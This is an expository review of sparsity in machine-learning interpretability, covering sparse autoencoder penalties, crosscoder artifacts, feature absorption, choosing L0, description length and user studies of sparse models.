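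*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers now use L1-trained SAEs mainly as a baseline, and that JumpReLU and TopK are the most common designs for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU with an L0 penalty, as does its successor for Gemma 3. Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B, uses TopK. Newer designs also build on JumpReLU. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) starts from trained JumpReLU SAEs and lowers their squared error by less than 2% at about 40 active latents.

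Barez and colleagues warn that better scores for sparsity and reconstruction don't reliably make the latents more useful to researchers. The ranking of sparse autoencoder designs also depends on the measure used. The case against L1 is stronger where its bias has led researchers to a wrong conclusion about a model.

### A false difference between two models

Companies turn a base model, which only predicts text, into a chat assistant by training it further. A crosscoder is an SAE that compares the two. It computes one code x from the activations of both models, but gives each latent j two columns, pⱼ for the base model and qⱼ for the chat model. The L1 version has the penalty

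λ times the sum of xⱼ(‖pⱼ‖₂ + ‖qⱼ‖₂) over all latents.

If pⱼ has length close to zero, the latent contributes almost nothing to the base model's reconstruction. Earlier researchers took such "chat-only" latents to be concepts the model had learned during chat training. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the L1 penalty can produce such latents even when both models have the concept.

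One cause is shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model. The crosscoder can set the two contributions separately by adjusting the column lengths, so the single-latent calculation applies to each. With λ = 0.5, each contribution falls by up to 0.25, to 0.75 for the chat model and zero for the base model. A concept that is merely weaker in the base model therefore appears to be absent from it, which Minder's team calls complete shrinkage.

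The other cause, latent decoupling, arises because L1 adds up sizes instead of counting latents. If a concept has strength 1 in both models, one shared latent adds λ(1 + 1) = 2λ to the loss. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that always activate together add the same amount, λ + λ. An L0 penalty would be lower for the shared latent, since it counts as one instead of two. Minder's team found chat-only and base-only latents in the L1 crosscoder whose directions were identical.

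To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of each chat-only latent's chat direction best fits the base model's activations, then divided this by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They calculated the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, where complete shrinkage would leave the concept, and for the part it had reconstructed, where decoupling would leave it.

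They trained L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, both with an average of 100 active latents. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 apparently chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. The BatchTopK crosscoder produced fewer apparent chat-only latents but more genuine ones, with almost no sign of either problem. The genuine ones included latents for false information, personal questions and several kinds of request that the chat model refuses. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, but not the L1 crosscoder, column lengths identified the latents that account for differences between the two models' predictions.

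### Whether the dictionary is the true one

Removing L1 doesn't guarantee that an SAE finds the features the network uses. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed SAEs with no L1 penalty or biases, whose encoder is the transpose of the decoder. They assumed that features sharing dimensions point in opposite directions or towards the corners of a regular polygon. Under this assumption, an SAE that has learned the true feature directions, A, minimises the reconstruction error, but its code, ReLU(AᵀAx), can differ from the true feature values, x.

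In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions. The first has the direction (1, 0), and the other two have the opposite directions (0, 1) and (0, −1). If the true strengths are (0.5, 1, 0.8), the activations are (0.5, 0.2) and the SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature, which is really the strongest, now appears weaker than the first, and the third is missing. The reconstruction is still perfect, so the mistake does not show up in the loss.

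Features can also vanish when the reconstruction is imperfect. With three directions 120° apart and true strengths of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0). L1 minimisation with non-negative entries would return (0.4, 0.2, 0), which is also wrong, though it recovers two of the three features in the right order. In both examples, too many features are active for the number of dimensions, so a sparser code explains the same activations. The failures are therefore due to missing information in y as well as a weak encoder.

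Cui and colleagues also proved that if features interfere only negatively, the SAE with the true directions recovers them fully as they become extremely rare. If this SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, it is also the only optimal solution, apart from the order of the latents. This is because nearly every non-zero input then contains a single feature, and the ReLU removes all the interference. Extreme rarity is a strong condition, since language-model SAEs typically have dozens of latents active on each token.

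Researchers can check whether repeated training produces the same dictionary for a language model, though they have no true dictionary to compare it with. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds can learn substantially different dictionaries. Barez and colleagues, who report this result, say that often fewer than half of the latents match. Frequent latents with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary much more. Broad groups of related latents may also be more stable than individual ones.

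This instability fits the theory. Dictionary learning can identify the true columns when they overlap little, but Barez and colleagues think that large overlaps are probably unavoidable in language models. They recommend treating an SAE's latents as one workable approximation among several. They also point out that few comparisons of SAE designs have checked whether differences between designs exceed those between seeds. One proposed solution is to train the language model further, together with an SAE whose columns must be orthogonal.

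### The case for keeping an L1-type penalty

L1 has a slope wherever a latent is active, so gradient descent can use it directly. TopK and JumpReLU cut latents off abruptly, and large SAEs that use them often need extra training methods to keep latents from dying. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without such methods. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to predict the remaining reconstruction error.

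Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that dead latents, a problem they call feature starvation, have a deeper cause. When the columns of A overlap heavily, a small change in y can cause a large change in the best L1 code, and a single-pass encoder struggles to learn such an unstable rule. For example, if the two active columns have an inner product of 0.99, shifting y by 0.01 in the direction of their difference moves the code by 0.1.

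Their remedy combines the elastic net with the adaptive lasso. The loss is

½‖y − ŷ‖₂² + λ₁(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) + λ₂‖x‖₂².

The squared L2 term makes the code more stable. In the example with two columns, λ₂ = 0.05 would reduce the largest change in the code from 0.1 to about 0.009. The language-model experiments used a much smaller λ₂ of 0.0001, which would reduce it only to 0.098. At that value, the term has a large effect only on columns even closer to dependent. The weights wᵢ come from a running average of each latent's activity. The most active latents get small weights, which limits shrinkage, and the least active get weights of up to 10.

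The table compares this design with TopK on two language models. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| Model | Approximate L0 | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, elastic net | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Pythia-70m | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
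| Pythia-70m | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The elastic-net SAE usually keeps more of its dictionary in use, but it always reconstructs the activations less well, and much less well on Llama. Chaudhry and colleagues also trained the TopK baseline without the auxiliary loss that Gao's team used to prevent dead latents, which made the baseline weaker than it could have been. The cause of the improvement is uncertain too. In discussing the Pythia results, Chaudhry and colleagues credit the improvement to heavier penalties on very active latents, but their formula gives those latents the lightest L1 penalties.

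Other penalties fall between L1 and L0. A cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE, uses latents at one layer to reconstruct the outputs of several MLP layers. In the version that Barez and colleagues describe, the penalty on a latent is proportional to tanh(cs), where s is the latent's value multiplied by the combined length of its columns and c is a constant. The tanh rises almost linearly for small s, as L1 does, but levels off near 1 for large s, so a strong latent gets about the same penalty as a very strong one. MCP and SCAD level off in the same way to reduce shrinkage in regression.

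Some evidence also suggests that L1's poor reconstruction scores understate the quality of its latents. Cui and colleagues cite a study by Minegishi's team that tested SAEs on words with several meanings and found that plain ReLU remained competitive with JumpReLU and TopK. No such evidence exists yet for the elastic-net design, because Chaudhry and colleagues left testing whether people can interpret its latents to future work.

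## What sparsity does for human understanding

No formula for sparsity or reconstruction error measures whether a person understands a model. The usual case for sparse models rests on a short argument:

1. A person can hold only a few items in mind at once.
2. A sparse model has few items.
3. A person can therefore follow a sparse model.

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit of short-term memory at about seven items, and later estimates are closer to four. If the items interact, the load grows faster than their number because, as *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) points out, a reader also has to consider every pair and larger group. Twenty items have 190 pairs, and 25,000 latents have more than 312 million.

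The argument assumes, without saying so, that each item means something to the reader. A two-term model of house prices explains little if its terms are "attribute 17" and "attribute 112". Tibshirani's prostate cancer model had three terms that any urologist would recognise, but the latents of a sparse autoencoder come without names. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) looked at the most informative latent for each of many classification tasks and had a language model describe it. Some descriptions fitted the task, such as "references to female individuals" for a task about the sex of historical figures. Others were wrong, and some latents seemed to have nothing to do with the task they helped solve.

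The word "follow" is also ambiguous. Researchers call a model simulatable if a person can work out what it will predict for a given input. Being able to do this is different from knowing when to rely on the model or noticing when it has made a mistake.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested these abilities separately in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. The model used either two attributes (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight attributes of each apartment, and the predictions were the same in every group, so only the presentation of the model differed between groups.

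The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those given a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

| Ability | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulating the model | Best with two visible coefficients, worst with eight |
| Following the model on ordinary apartments | No significant difference between two visible coefficients and eight hidden ones |
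| Correcting the model on a very unusual apartment | Worse with visible coefficients |

The unusual apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see that coefficient gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

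In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they heard about the model, and the difference disappeared. It came back in the fourth, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team concluded that the coefficients had probably distracted participants from the apartment itself. If so, limited attention is a reason to prefer short models, but it also explains why displaying even a short model can do harm. The number of attributes had no strong effect on whether people corrected the mistakes.

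The coefficients did help the researchers find the model's errors. The researchers designed the unusual apartments after seeing from the coefficients that extra bathrooms would mislead the model. The participants were members of the public making quick estimates, but someone whose job is to audit a model might use the coefficients as the researchers did.

### Sparse final layers

An image classifier usually ends with a linear layer, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, called deep features. In ResNet-50, each class score uses 2,048 deep features. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, refitted only the last layer, using the elastic net. With 20 to 30 features per class, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

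They then tested whether people could predict the model's behaviour. Each participant saw pictures illustrating five of the features used for some class, with their weights, but not the name of the class. The participant then chose which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. Over 1,000 tasks, people chose correctly 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense one. Random guessing would give 33.3%.

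Five features are a fair sample of 20 or 30, but a tiny sample of 2,048. Showing only the dense layer's most important features would not solve this, because they omit much of what drives its predictions. With only the ten largest weights per class, the dense layer reached 58.5% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for the sparse layer. Without those ten weights, the dense layer still reached 55.2%.

Wong and colleagues also used sparse layers to find faults. One language model was meant to detect toxic comments without treating the names of religious or other groups as a sign of toxicity. Its sparse version had the opposite bias and treated those names as strong evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments changed the sparse model's prediction to "non-toxic" 74.4% of the time. The same edit changed the original dense model's prediction 62.2% of the time,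 so the sparse layer had helped expose a fault in the original model.

The deep features still come from a dense network, so a sparse last layer reduces the number of features a person has to interpret without making each one easier to understand. People could interpret them only through word clouds and computer-generated images, and for ordinary image networks these images are often hard to understand. The paper's main examples therefore come from networks whose training makes the features easier to recognise.

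### Preference, correctness and understanding

Two other user studies give reasons not to treat simplicity as a measure of understanding. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features in an explanation affects whether people can pick the more accurate of two models. The estimated effect was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), 73 participants tended to prefer the simpler of two solutions to an optimisation problem, but the complexity measures explained only about 8% of the variation in their choices. Their preference also doesn't show that they understood the simpler solution better.

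Even fully correct explanations did not ensure that people predicted a model's output well in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). The study used artificial data with a known decision rule, so the researchers could add exact amounts of error to the explanations. Moderate errors made people's predictions worse, and larger errors made little further difference. Part of the problem is effort, which strongly affects whether people check and override an AI's wrong decisions, according to *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026).

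### Sparse models for high-stakes decisions

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist and prominent advocate of sparse models, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that any explanation of a complicated model must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She concludes that people should use models simple enough to read directly when making decisions about bail or credit.

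Rudin's main example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula and more than 100 possible inputs. Because the model uses only age, sex and prior offences, a defence lawyer can check each input for clerical errors and challenge the rule itself. Unlike participants in the apartment experiments, the lawyer doesn't have to spot a mistake at a glance.

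Rudin also argues that simple models are not generally less accurate when the inputs are already meaningful quantities. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) supports this for financial data. Removing terms from equations that predict outcomes such as fraud lowered the main accuracy score by at most 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton argues that no type of model is inherently interpretable, since a linear model with thousands of terms can be harder for a person to work through than a small neural network. To match a neural network's accuracy, a linear model may also need heavily processed inputs that mean little to a reader.

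Lipton also questions what a coefficient means. In a model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency, because people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated. Sparsity can make this worse, because when a model drops a variable, the correlated variables that remain take over part of its effect, and a reader of the short model can't see this.

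### How sparsity can hide a feature

Sparsity can also mislead when it determines the items themselves, as in a sparse autoencoder. Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" by the direction p and the word "short" by the direction c, where p and c are perpendicular and have length 1. Since "short" starts with S, c never appears without p. Two dictionaries can represent this:

| Input | Latents with columns p and c | Latents with columns p and p + c |
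|---|---|---|
| Another word starting with S: p | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| The word "short": p + c | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both dictionaries rebuild every input exactly, but the one with the column p + c needs only one latent for "short", so minimising L0 selects it. Its first latent seems to detect words starting with S, yet it does not activate for "short". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

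An L1 penalty has the same effect, and it draws the SAE towards absorption gradually. Let δ be a number between 0 and 1, and give the SAE these weights:

- encoder rows p − δc and c
- decoder columns p and c + δp

For the input p + c, the latents are 1 − δ and 1. The reconstruction, (1 − δ)p + (c + δp), equals p + c for every δ. The L1 norm of the code is 2 − δ, so raising δ lowers the penalty without adding reconstruction error. If the columns must have length 1, the L1 norm becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls steadily, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1.

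Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. An L1-trained SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but learned the absorbing dictionary when one occurred only alongside another.

The researchers found the same pattern in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One latent activates on most words that start with S but not on "short". Another latent activates on "short", and its column points slightly in the "starts with S" direction. Its alignment with that direction is only about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Switching off the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of its column, switching it off no longer had much effect, so the model had been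 using that part.

To measure absorption more widely, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a word's first letter from the model's activations. They looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the latents for that letter. They counted a word as absorbed if a single other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller numbers of L1 and TopK SAEs for other models. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The true rate is probably higher, because the test misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent activates weakly.

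First letters matter little in themselves, but *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* points out that the same problem is a danger for AI safety. A latent that seems to detect deception could fail to activate on one particular kind of deception, and the examples on which it does activate would not reveal the gap.

Researchers have proposed several fixes. Matryoshka SAEs require the earliest latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, so gaps in a general latent increase the reconstruction error. Another fix uses the same weights for the encoder and the decoder. In the example, the first latent's encoder direction would then be p instead of p − c, and the latent would activate on "short". *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs* reports that sharing the weights removes absorption in small artificial models. *C²R* (2026) instead adds a penalty meant to keep latents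 consistent across inputs.

### Choosing the wrong L0

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE forced below it learns the wrong features. Yet researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, as if any low L0 were acceptable.

For example, suppose an SAE may use only one latent per input, and there are two features of strength 1 with perpendicular directions. Both are present in a quarter of inputs, each appears alone in an eighth, and half the inputs contain neither. If the SAE's decoder columns are the true directions, it misses one feature whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.25. Tilting each column 10° towards the other makes both columns wrong but lowers the average error to 0.17, because the error falls more on inputs with both features than it rises on inputs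 with one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with 50 artificial features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had an error of 4.88, so the correct dictionary would rank below the incorrect one on the usual plot. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not a local minimum, so training moves away from it wherever it starts.

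The errors follow the correlations between features. A latent picks up a positive amount of every feature that tends to occur with its own, and a negative amount of every feature that tends to be absent when its own is present. The latent for French poetry might therefore contain a small negative amount of the Harry Potter feature. Setting L0 too low affected every latent, while setting it too high also mixed features but left many latents correct.

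For real models, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average overlap between the SAE's columns, since columns become more alike when the same features are mixed into many of them. In the artificial data, this overlap was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and near that value small sets of latents were also best at predicting labelled properties of text. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The measure is better at ruling out values that are much too low than at finding the best one, because the overlap sometimes stays nearly flat over a wide range.

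There may be no single best L0. In the first-letter study, the cleanest latents came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half, and the results varied from letter to letter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that one L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. When in doubt, starting high seems safer. In the artificial data, lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training gave the correct features, while raising it from 2 to 11 left many of them wrong.

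### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey propose a different target. Imagine sending a model's activations to a friend who already has the dictionary. For each token, the message must say which latents are active and how strongly. If D is the number of latents and each strength takes B bits, the message needs at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits.

This is the description length of the code. Lowering L0 shortens the message only if D does not grow too much. The table gives the lengths for GPT-2, with B = 7. For the raw activations, the message contains all 768 numbers in a fixed order, so each number takes only B bits, without the log₂ D term.

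| Description | Numbers sent | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 latents | 65 | 1,405 |
| The raw activations | 768 | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible passage of 128 tokens | 1 | 2,006 |

The last row has the lowest possible L0, but its dictionary is a list of passages and explains nothing about them. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits, which comes from multiplying B by log₂ D instead of adding them. The SAE's description is shorter with either calculation, though the comparison somewhat favours the SAE because its reconstruction is approximate.

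Description length can also show when a separate latent for a combination of features is worthwhile. Suppose features A and B are each present in 10% of inputs, independently of each other. An SAE can have one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent version always has a lower L0, here 0.19 instead of 0.20. But with the most efficient code for each latent, it increases the average description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits, so the extra latent isn't worthwhile. If A and B instead occur together in 8% of inputs, the three-latent version reduces the average from 0.938 to 0.685 bits, so the extra latent is worthwhile.

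The method doesn't automatically prevent absorption. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal, and half of those animals are birds:

| Latents | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Bird" and "animal other than a bird" | 0.50 | 1.62 |
| "Animal" and "bird", sent separately | 0.75 | 1.81 |
| "Animal", then "bird" only if there is an animal | 0.75 | 1.50 |

The absorbing dictionary in the first row beats the dictionary in the second on both measures. The natural description becomes the shortest only when the code can use the fact that every bird is an animal. Ayonrinde's team therefore recommends SAEs with a built-in hierarchy, where a specific latent can be active only if the corresponding general latent is active.

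A short description can be unreadable, as a compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity, which means that a reader can understand each latent separately and combine the explanations. They tried the approach on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with equal reconstruction error. The sparsest SAE had latents resembling whole digits, the densest had small fragments, and the one with the shortest description had pen strokes that several digits share. The strokes look like sensible parts, but the researchers did not test whether they improve human understanding.

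For a network's weights, L0 is a better guide to description length. The shortest possible description is uncomputable, so Barth and von Petersenn (2025), in *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets*, approximate its length by multiplying the number of non-zero weights by the bits per weight. But their goal is better generalisation from limited data, and a network that generalises well can still be unreadable.

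### Many sparse models that fit equally well

Even a sparse model that a person understands completely may be one of many that fit the data about equally well. Suppose the estate agent wants a model with a single attribute. Floor area explains 64.0% of the variation in price, and the number of bedrooms explains 62.4%. A few more sales could reverse their order, and the best model would then use bedrooms and give floor area a weight of zero.

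With 30 candidate variables, there are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and the statistician Leo Breiman noted in 2001 that quite different sets can have errors within 1% of the lowest. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best. Branch and bound can list the sets of variables these models use if the solver discards only branches whose lower bound on error exceeds the best error plus the tolerance.

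A large Rashomon set helps Rudin's case, because the more models fit well, the more likely one of them is simple. An analyst can then choose the model whose terms make most sense to the people who will use it. But that freedom is also a reason to be careful about treating the chosen model as a discovery. A zero coefficient for bedrooms doesn't mean that buyers ignore them. If every model in the set contains some measure of size, the agent can conclude that size helps to predict price, but not that adding a room would raise the price.

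How much a reader can conclude from one sparse model therefore depends on what the model is for. If a court uses the three-part rule for rearrest, the rule is the complete reason for each prediction, even though other good rules exist. Someone who wants to learn why people are rearrested needs to know what the good models have in common. An SAE's dictionary describes another model, and a new random seed can produce a different dictionary. To find out whether that model uses a latent in the way its label suggests, a researcher has to change the latent and see what happens, as Chanin and colleagues did with "short".
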